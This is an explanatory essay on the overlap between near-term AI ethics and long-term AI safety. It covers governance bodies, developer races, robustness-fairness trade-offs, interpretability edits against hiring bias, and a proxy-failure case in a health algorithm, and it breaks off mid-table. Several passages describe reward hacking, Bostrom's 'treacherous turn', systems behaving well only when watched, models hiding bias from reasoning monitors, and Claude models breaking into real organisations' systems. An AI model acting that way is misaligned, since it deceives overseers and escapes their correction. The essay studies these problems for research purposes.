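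Baum thought the decisive factor was continuity between near-term AI and AGI, for which the number of years between them is only a rough proxy. If near-term techniques and social issues persist until someone builds AGI, a presentist who studies them is also studying something that shapes AGI. A longer wait usually brings more change, but AGI might require a single further breakthrough that takes many decades to find, while the rest of AI stays much the same.

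The hypothesis would hold if the technology persisted, or if the institutions and disputes around it persisted while the technology changed. Baum is not a computer scientist, so he said little about the technology and left that section of his paper as a placeholder for people with the expertise. His evidence therefore concerns institutions and behaviour, and much of it relies on path dependence. He found strong support for the hypothesis in governance institutions, some support in militaries, and ambiguous evidence in collective action. He left corporate development for later research.

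### The Global Partnership on AI

Baum's example of a lasting governance institution was the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. He expected something similar from a body that Canada and France were setting up, first called the International Panel on AI and then the Global Partnership on AI. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The founding documents mentioned privacy, work and human rights but not AGI. Baum thought long-term issues might still enter its work if people who cared about them took part.

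The Partnership began on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), 17 days after Baum's paper appeared. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) recounts that the United States stayed out at first, and that when it joined, the Trump administration wanted a name that did not recall the IPCC. Canada and France ran the substantive work through centres in Montreal and Paris, so other members felt they had little control. Governments also found it nearly impossible to fund centres that belonged to other governments. Contributions were minimal or voluntary, and staff left frequently.

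The members also disagreed about what the Partnership was for. Many of its experts thought their job was to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that the experts should supply practical tools. Brookings blames this confusion for a lack of useful output, although membership grew from 15 to 29. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, which already had a stable budget and a formal way for experts to advise governments.

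The merged body kept the GPAI name. It has 46 member countries and the European Union, all with equal status, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. GPAI (2026) reported that ministers meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and discussed priorities including AI agents and AI in agriculture.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is an OECD working paper with written and oral contributions from GPAI delegates. Its scenarios cover long-term issues, including variants with AGI and superintelligence. The acknowledgements also name Carina Prunkl and Stuart Russell, so people interested in the long term took part, much as Baum had hoped. The paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or of GPAI members, and it is not evidence that any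 government changed a policy.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a body closer to the original idea of an IPCC for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Brookings had advised the UN the year before to use an existing body instead of creating another. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers subjects relevant to both camps: human rights, child safety, economic effects and the future course of AI capabilities.

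This record only partly bears out Baum's "strong support". The Partnership's name and most of its founding aims survived for six years, but its original organisation lasted only four, and another institution took over the role he compared with the IPCC's. The demand for such a body persisted best. That is enough for the hypothesis, which needs continuity of issues and institutions in general, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who puts years of effort into one organisation.

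### Races between developers

In a collective action problem, each participant's interest conflicts with the group's. AI developers might all be better off if they all tested their systems carefully, but each has a reason to test less than its rivals and finish first. Researchers had described this problem both for the race to AGI and for present military AI. Baum considered three kinds of solution that social scientists had found elsewhere.

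- Governments could regulate. Baum thought a world authority with the power to stop dangerous projects had no chance in the foreseeable future and could itself become tyrannical. Even a modest treaty would be difficult, since developers can work anywhere and countries differ greatly in their access to AI.
- Private owners could restrict access, as the owner of a fishery can by charging for it. Software is hard to fence off, but advanced chips come from a few large factories. The difficulty is that the benefits of restraint would go mostly to other people, so chip makers would have little reason to demand it.
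- Developers could organise themselves. Baum cited the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and campaign groups that had recently admitted its first Chinese member, Baidu. Such efforts often succeed in other fields, but those in AI were too young to judge.

Chip makers now have even less reason to insist on caution, because doing so would put very large orders at risk. Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Self-organisation has gone further, with help from governments. GPAI ministers want more companies to report under the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began, but the code is voluntary.

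Baum called this area ambiguous because he could not tell whether any solution would work. That seems too cautious, since his hypothesis concerns only whether both camps have reason to care about the problem, solved or not. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists races between companies and countries among ten risks that are "present today", and warns that developers may test their systems too little. Presentists can worry about the unsafe products, and futurists about developers making a habit of rushing.

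### Profits from research on AGI

Baum asked whether companies could profit from research towards AGI before anyone achieved it. He used the term "AGI profit–R&D synergy" for any circumstance in which long-term research and development on AGI delivers short-term profits. Without this synergy, a company that pursues AGI spends money for years with nothing to sell, and may welcome a reason to slow down. But if each step towards AGI brings in money, rules that delay the next step immediately cost the company revenue. Baum feared that AI companies would then fund publications that cast doubt on the risks, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had.

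In 2019 this still looked like an open question. Parson and colleagues described the leading companies as rich enough, and secure enough in their existing markets, to afford speculative research some distance from commercial use. The companies made their money elsewhere and did the research partly to attract talented people.

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell the general-purpose models they develop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's alone reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), but the company warned in its filing with the American securities regulator that growth may slow sharply.

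Baum's definition requires profit, not just revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Its revenue was well above its computing bill, but the company has other costs, and the bill is growing fast. A stricter reader could also object that nobody knows whether present models lead to AGI. If they don't, the revenue comes from an ordinary product and Baum's term doesn't apply.

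Neither reservation much weakens the worry about governance. A company that isn't profitable this year can still resist a rule that would reduce its sales, and may resist harder if it has already promised to buy more computing power. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. The synergy holds for Baum's purpose. It is also his best case for a shared subject, because people who worry about corporate power today and people who worry about reckless development of AGI are looking at the same companies and incentives.

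These figures show that the companies have a motive, but not that they have acted on it as Baum feared. His example was a think tank that warned in 2019 of an "unchecked techno-panic" over AI, and he said he could not establish whether industry money had influenced it.

### Militaries

Armed forces fund AI research, use the results and plan decades ahead, so Baum expected them to stay involved throughout the medium term. Some already took an interest in AGI. The US Department of Defense had commissioned a report on it, and American military agencies funded several academic AGI projects, though none looked like the large strategic programme that some futurists imagined.

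Baum thought militaries might even encourage caution. The Pentagon's report treated reliability, accountability and similar qualities as a possible roadblock to using AI in weapons, because commanders do not want unpredictable equipment. But this caution depends on peace. Asked whether the United States would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He was recalling that the country had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare between the wars and dropped its objection immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

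Militaries have since moved towards the general-purpose models that everyone else uses. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. This supports Baum's hypothesis, since the systems that now raise questions about targeting and accountability come from companies that are also trying to build AGI. But the contracts don't show whether military customers make those companies more careful. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* still leaves open whether competition over AI and its militarisation will make conflict worse.

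### The Collingridge dilemma

Baum valued the medium term because both camps might care about it. A different argument is that the medium term is the best time to act. The early effects of a technology are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, people have invested in the technology and resist changing it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. Parson and colleagues called it a real tension but not an absolute rule.

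The University of Cambridge essay on moving beyond "near-term" and "long-term", which continues Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism, applied the dilemma to both camps. People who study present harms tend to react to scandals. Bias in parole software and the transfer of British hospital records to DeepMind became prominent only after something had gone wrong, and mistakes become harder to repair as AI enters more important parts of society. People who study human-level AI start early enough, but they have to make such broad assumptions that their conclusions give little guidance for decisions now.

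The essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead to the likely applications of current research. This period might be a "sweet spot" because it is close enough to predict from present trends but far enough away that nothing is entrenched. One of the essay's examples is language models that damage public debate by running large numbers of fake online personas. Around 2020, researchers could foresee this use, and governments still had time to prepare for it.

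It also calls for new methods. Forecasting needs both AI researchers, who know which developments are technically plausible, and people from the many groups AI will affect, who know what those developments would mean for them. Existing techniques tend to favour either deep expertise or wide participation. Parson's focus on actors has the same difficulty, since a lawyer can describe what a company wants but may not know what it will be able to build.

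There may be no sweet spot, a period when people can foresee the effects of AI and still change course. If an industry becomes entrenched before anyone understands its effects, that period never occurs. The UN panel gave a similar warning in July 2026, saying that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from December 2026, calls this an "evidence dilemma" and recommends relying less on forecasts. Governments could reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far damage spreads and keep the ability to change course. A hospital that can keep running without its AI system is better protected against a cyberattack, a biased model and a supplier's bankruptcy, whichever comes first. Both camps could support these measures without agreeing on which period to study.

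### A middle period when AI moves quickly

The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over five years, task complexity would grow about 380-fold at the slower rate and about 33,000-fold at the faster one. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of 86 at the start of the period that the Cambridge essay recommended, and they would differ by far more after fifteen years. The trend may also stop, so the real uncertainty is larger.

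Official forecasters have responded by covering more possibilities over a shorter period. Hobbs and colleagues described four courses that AI might take up to 2030.

| Course | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month |
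| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

They considered all four courses plausible on the evidence up to October 2025 and gave no probabilities. The first now looks least plausible, because AI kept improving over the following year. The British government's scenarios also run to 2030 and include a sudden acceleration. In Baum's terms, a government that plans four years ahead therefore has to consider medium-term and long-term AI together.

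Baum expected the categories to shift over time. He defined them from the standpoint of 2019 and 2020, so much of the AI in use in late 2026 would have counted as medium-term when he wrote. This allows a rough check of the empirical version of his hypothesis. Both camps came to regard the large language models of the 2020s as important, but they then quarrelled over them, for example in the dispute over the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Baum seems to have been right that a technology between the near and the long term would interest both camps, but too hopeful that this shared interest would draw attention away from their dispute.

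If AGI is only a few years away, the hypothesis is almost trivially true. The curves overlap everywhere, as in the first row of the invented example, because the AI that presentists study is also the last generation before AGI. A separate medium-term research programme would then add little, and it would be more useful to ask how to divide the work on current systems.

Parson's definition holds up better than Baum's when AI advances this quickly, because its lower boundary depends on what AI does in society rather than on what it could do. Organisations change more slowly than models. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose quickly, from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025, but about four in five still did not use it. Even if a system able to run a whole industry appeared next year, companies would have to hand over decisions to it, and courts and legislators would have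 to decide who is responsible for the results. These changes would take time, and people could study and influence them whether or not the system counted as AGI.

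## Technical problems said to matter on both timescales

Baum's medium-term paper left technical questions to experts. Several experts had already argued that some technical work is useful in both the near and long term, because it addresses faults that present systems share with much more capable ones. If they are right, a researcher who fixes such a fault now is also doing the early work on advanced AI that Ng thought unproductive.

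### The Concrete Problems agenda

The argument draws most on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in June 2016. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They supported research on fairness and privacy but treated those as separate subjects.

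| Problem | Source of the fault | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want is too expensive to do often | Throw away someone's phone |
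| Safe exploration | The robot is still learning | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The surroundings differ from those in training | Use its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first two problems are cases of a misspecified objective, a target that differs from what the designers want. The paper mostly avoids superintelligence, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It does predict that the problems will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision and in more complicated surroundings.

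Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, said in a conversation with Baum that summer that the same problems in a system more powerful than people would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). He called his disagreement with the long-term camp tactical. He wanted problems that could be tested on real systems, because researchers would learn from each test which part of a problem they had understood, and he hoped the results would help explain the later dangers.

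This framing appealed to sceptics. Amodei recalled that Oren Etzioni, who would soon argue in print that few experts saw AI as a threat, had praised the authors as the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought much of the doubt about long-term risk came from its vagueness, since nobody had explained how to work on it. Conn had noticed something similar while watching four White House events on AI. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control, transparency and bias.

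In her 2018 post denying a trade-off between immediate and longer-term safety work, Krakovna also argued that both would benefit if AI researchers became used to anticipating risks. She counted interpretability and adversarial examples as shared technical problems, but she wanted more people to work on them in current systems "while keeping scalability to more advanced future systems in mind". A method that works only on today's models would not meet that condition, so whether a particular piece of work helps both camps has to be judged case by case.

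### Robustness when the data change

A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. People focused on near-term concerns care about this because the errors often affect people who were missing from the data. Amodei gave Baum two examples. A speech recogniser trained on Americans without strong accents did very badly with accented speech. Google's photo software, trained mostly on pictures of white people, labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei thought the software should have detected that the pictures were unlike its training data and been more careful about choosing a label.

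People focused on long-term concerns want the same ability in AI systems that act on their own. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 are an early example of the problem, because they often disregarded evidence that they had left a simulation.

Adversarial examples are a deliberate form of the problem, and the usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example x with correct label y, the developer searches for the alteration δ, within a small limit ε, that maximises the model's error L(f(x + δ), y). The developer then trains the model f on the altered examples to minimise the average of these maximum errors.

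This defence can affect groups of data very unequally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes of equal size. The table gives its percentage error rates for four of the classes.

| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack |
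|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every picture in all four classes, so adversarial training helped with each class. But it protected cars much better than cats, and it also made the classifier mislabel a third of the unaltered cat pictures.

Xu and colleagues explained this with a simplified model of two classes, one of them harder because its examples are more spread out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the easy class centres on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The dividing line that makes the fewest errors overall is at about −0.8 and misclassifies 1.3 percent of the easy class and 3.0 percent of the hard one. An attacker who can move any example by 1 in effect brings the centres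 to −2 and +2. The best line is then at about −0.3, nearer to the hard class. On unaltered data, this new line misclassifies 0.4 percent of the easy class but 4.7 percent of the hard one. The gap widens without anyone intending to favour the easy class, because training minimises the average error.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and types of model, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. Giving more weight to the weaker classes reduced the model's overall accuracy or robustness. Later methods did better. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusted the strength of the attack for each class and reported 5 to 10 percent higher accuracy on the worst class. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several groups still working on the problem.

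Xu and colleagues suggested that a face recognition system might end up protecting some ethnic communities better than others, but their experiments involved categories such as cats and cars, not people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared men and women, using 45,222 records from a well-known dataset on income. Their models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rate of positive predictions was about 19 percentage points higher for men than for women. An attack widened this gap by about 5 points in ordinary models but by less than 1 point in adversarially trained ones, though adversarial training left nearly all of the original gap in place.

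Rivas and Frank had to add a separate fairness constraint to halve the original gap, and this lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with adversarial training alone. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the models had correctly classified the incomes of men more often than those of women, but the constraint also reversed this inequality on average. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and colleagues, in which adversarial training made predictions on the same dataset less fair by one measure.

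Near-term and long-term researchers both need robustness, but the evidence does not support the idea that progress for one camp is progress for the other. A long-term researcher could report a real improvement in average robustness that left some people worse off. In principle, researchers can address this fairly simply by reporting results for each group as well as the average, but they have to know which groups matter.

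### Interpretability and bias in hiring

People working on near-term concerns usually want interpretability to help the people a system affects. If a program rejects someone's loan application, that person needs to know what to challenge or change. Long-term researchers want to examine the internal workings of systems whose statements they may not be able to trust. One of their tools is the probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model represents a sentence as true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in their 2026 study of the two fields, quote a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann that such probes might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. A lie detector with that fault could do well in tests but fail to detect an actual lie.

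The clearest case of one camp's methods helping with the other's problem comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés and changed the names to signal a different race or gender. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

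The instructions worked with simple prompts, and the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed less than about 2 percent bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, the opposite direction from the bias in the sentencing software that Crawford and Calo wrote about. The bias persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description.

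Instead of writing a better instruction, they edited the models' activations, the numbers with which a model represents a text internally. The method has four steps, shown here for race:

1. Run the model on texts about black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some scaling, the result is a direction u along which the model's representations of the two groups differ.
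3. Find b, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. For each new text with activations v, replace v with v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v,u⟩ is the position of v along the direction.

For example, if black applicants averaged 3 along this direction and white applicants averaged 1, the edit would put every applicant at 2 and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. The model could then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, in every layer of the model.

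Bias fell below 2.5 percent in every test and usually below 1 percent. Although the directions came from short invented scenarios, the edit also worked on real résumés. It still worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned either a historically black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The loss of general ability varied. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the score of the smaller of two Gemma 3 models fell by 3.7.

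The technique had already passed between the two fields. Early researchers on concept erasure wanted to remove protected attributes such as gender from a model's representations. Others later found similar directions in these representations for behaviours such as refusing a request, and Karvonen and Marks took their version of the edit from a paper on refusal. Marks worked at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a funder of long-term research that Krakovna had described as interested in advanced AI, supported their work on hiring discrimination through a grant to Karvonen.

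Later studies mostly confirm the bias but raise doubts about the remedy. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés, using an automated search for factors that influenced decisions but did not appear in the model's stated reasons. They again found preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points for women and black applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés. Telling the models to ignore gender did not help, but removing the names nearly eliminated the effect. An employer can remove names without any interpretability research, though doing so would not have dealt with the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test.

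Other attempts at editing have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models with a related method, but the method worked poorly when the form of the prompt changed. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that interventions against bias had little effect on it, but unpredictably changed how often two small models made things up. In one model, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse.

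An edit can also change a decision without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three simple methods of changing the gender in a model's representation. Newly trained probes could still recover the original gender 89 to 99 percent of the time. None of the three is exactly the method Karvonen and Marks used, and Karvonen and Marks were trying to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase the concepts. Stopping that influence may be enough for an employer, but it is less reassuring to someone who hopes to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a powerful model, because a capable system might find another way to use whatever remains.

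Interpretability may also reveal bias that ordinary tests miss. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined how models internally represent an applicant's expertise. These representations affected hiring rates and differed between demographic groups, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. A different prompt might have brought the bias out in the decisions.

### Human oversight

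Oversight means that a person can check what a system does and correct it. In the near term, this requires someone with enough time, information and authority to overrule the system. Researchers concerned with the long term also worry about work too extensive or difficult for any person to check, and about systems that prevent people from switching them off. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a robot could ask a few questions about what belongs to people and predict the remaining answers, since people would be unlikely to buy a robot that asked about every object.

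Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined two fatal crashes in which oversight failed even though a human had the means to intervene. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida. The driver could have taken over at any moment, but had come to rely on the system and was not ready to act. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

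Raji and Dobbe noticed a resemblance between the Uber crash and "absent supervision", a test problem that DeepMind researchers, including Krakovna, had published in 2017. The resemblance is limited, because the DeepMind test checks whether a system behaves differently when its supervisor is away, and Uber's car would have driven the same way whether or not the operator was watching. Better management might have prevented the crash, but it would do little about a system that behaves well only when it is watched.

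People focused on long-term concerns can learn something more useful from the hiring experiments. Some researchers propose supervising advanced models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned either as a factor, so anyone relying on it would have missed the bias.

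Arcuschin and colleagues found a less extreme result. In many of their tests, the models mentioned the factor that influenced them, although a remark that gender was "not a factor" also counted as a mention. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard tasks, where a model needs to work through the steps, than in screening résumés, where it can easily invent a plausible reason afterwards. That would help people who want to monitor difficult and dangerous work. The experiment still documents the failure they fear, in an ordinary task where anyone can measure it.

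### The overlap between the two literatures

These examples show that a result can be useful to both camps, but not how often this happens. The 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how much the two camps' problems overlap. Its sample includes 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, starting in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

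Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks for each field, with 60 categories for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract, first using only the list for the paper's own field and then both lists. They counted an overlap when a paper from one field fitted a category from the other.

| Subject | In ethics papers | In safety papers |
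|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that are missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling models |
| Changes in data | Whether a system stays fair | Whether it keeps performing well |
| Benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Mostly in one field | Workplace management by algorithm, lack of any appeal against decisions, unequal environmental effects | Unsafe exploration, tampering with rewards, collusion between AI systems |

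This supports the claim that robustness and interpretability are shared subjects, though the two fields usually ask different questions about them. One person classified the papers by reading their abstracts, and nobody checked the results independently. The classification also treats misleading written reasoning as a concern found mostly in safety research, even though the hiring experiments show that it matters for discrimination too.

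Working on the same subject has led to little joint work. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted as connecting the two fields dealt with robustness against attack, compared with 20 percent of the papers that did not engage with the other field. The connecting papers are mostly about values and governance, which is surprising if technical problems are the easiest common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how the two fields' safeguards affect one another and who is harmed when they conflict. The research on adversarial training is an example of what such studies could find.

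An earlier review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*, covered only safety research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 of 2,783 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors or unusual cases in the data. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, which includes systems that nobody can interpret. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

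Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, and that dividing it into near-term and long-term problems may oversimplify it. Their search method made this conclusion more likely. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common term in statistics, so the collection includes work on noisy data by researchers who may never have thought about advanced AI. They acknowledge that it also leaves out most preprints and the online forums where much of the long-term discussion takes place. The review shows that there is plenty of research on making present systems safe, but it provides less evidence about what people worried about superintelligence work on.

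### Institutions and affected people

Raji and Dobbe, writing at the AI Now Institute, think the Concrete Problems agenda leaves out too much. It defines an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, which assumes that the designer's intentions are good. They point to the Netflix Prize, a competition in which Netflix released customers' viewing records so that entrants could improve its film recommendations. The loss of privacy was a side effect that came with a benefit to the company, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up competition after customers sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without the law that protects such records. Better objectives for the algorithm would not have resolved this conflict between the company and its customers.

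Some harm also occurs before a system makes any decision. Companies collect millions of photos of faces to train recognition software, and pay people poorly to label disturbing material. These harms are not among the five problems because no fault in the finished model causes them.

Another of Raji and Dobbe's cases concerns the choice of task. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to recommend treatments. Because of privacy laws, the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead of patients' records, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted badly to new evidence. American regulators approved an important new drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.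 The centre ended the project before doctors trusted the system enough to use it on patients. A related IBM project in genomics did much better because genetic data are consistent and well structured. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some uses suit machine learning and others are unsafe, and that the people affected should help set the safety requirements.

This criticism is right that the technical agenda leaves some problems out, but the agenda can still help. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the company's managers failed to supervise the operator. Correcting either failure might have saved the pedestrian's life. Editing a hiring model can reduce discrimination between applicants, but it cannot settle whether an employer should let a language model reject people at all.

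### Problems that appear only in very capable systems

An objection from the long-term side is that comparisons with present systems can be misleading. Amodei and colleagues observed that an AI system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can game its objective dangerously, and suggested that this was one reason the problem had been so little studied. A cleaning robot that switches off its camera is easy to catch, but a system that understands how people evaluate it could hide the mess in places they don't check.

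Bostrom had described an extreme version, the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence*. A machine with harmful goals might cooperate while it is weak, because it expects people to correct it or shut it down otherwise, and stop cooperating once they no longer can. Its good behaviour in earlier tests would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later. Neither the photo software nor the Uber car could have failed this way, so someone who learned about AI safety only from such cases might not think to look for it.

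A method may also depend on how developers currently build AI. Karvonen and Marks's edit works because these models represent race and gender roughly as directions in their activations, and a system built on other principles might not represent them that way. Methods do not always carry over even within one family of models. In their early trials, a simpler edit that set the position along each direction to zero worked on Gemma 2 but left the newer Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

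The agenda's defenders can reply that researchers find this out by testing a method on successive generations of models, as Krakovna's condition requires. Such tests can show that a method is becoming less effective while there is still time to replace it. They are less reliable for deception, because a system able to deceive its testers might also pass the test for deception. Methods that examine a system's internal workings have an advantage here over methods that rely on its behaviour or its stated reasons, but only if they detect what their designers think they detect.

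## Misspecified objectives in fairness and in safety research

The misspecified objective is the best candidate for a technical problem that near-term and long-term researchers share. Two of the five problems on the Concrete Problems agenda stem from it. Fairness researchers have studied the same fault in software for hospitals and employers, usually under names such as label bias or proxy failure. Safety researchers mostly study it as reward hacking.

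### How a proxy can fail one group

U is the true objective, and P is the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for U. In an invented example, a clinic has room for three of six patients in a programme that helps the sickest people most. U is the number of chronic illnesses among the patients it admits. The clinic has no convenient record of illnesses, so it ranks patients by P, their medical bills. Group B receives half as much care as group A for the same illness.

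| Patient | Illnesses | Bills (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 12 |
| A2 | 4 | 8 |
| A3 | 3 | 6 |
| B1 | 7 | 7 |
| B2 | 5 | 5 |
| B3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by bills admits A2 and leaves out B2, who is sicker.

| Clinic ranks by | Patients admitted | U for group A | U for group B | Total U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | B1, A1, B2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Bills | A1, A2, B1 | 10 | 7 | 17 |

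Group B loses 5 of its 12 points, but the total falls by only 1, so a manager who looked at the total would think bills worked well. Checking each group separately would not reveal the fault either, because the bills rank patients correctly within each group. The fault appears only when someone compares the two groups using a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending.

### Cost in place of need

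American health systems run programmes like this one, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets in. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Its makers usually keep the details secret, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the inputs, scores and target of one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

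The main sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

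The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A more accurate prediction of cost would have had the same bias, whatever the causes.

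To estimate how many places black patients had lost, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is an ideal figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which real software has to predict.

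They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different target. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
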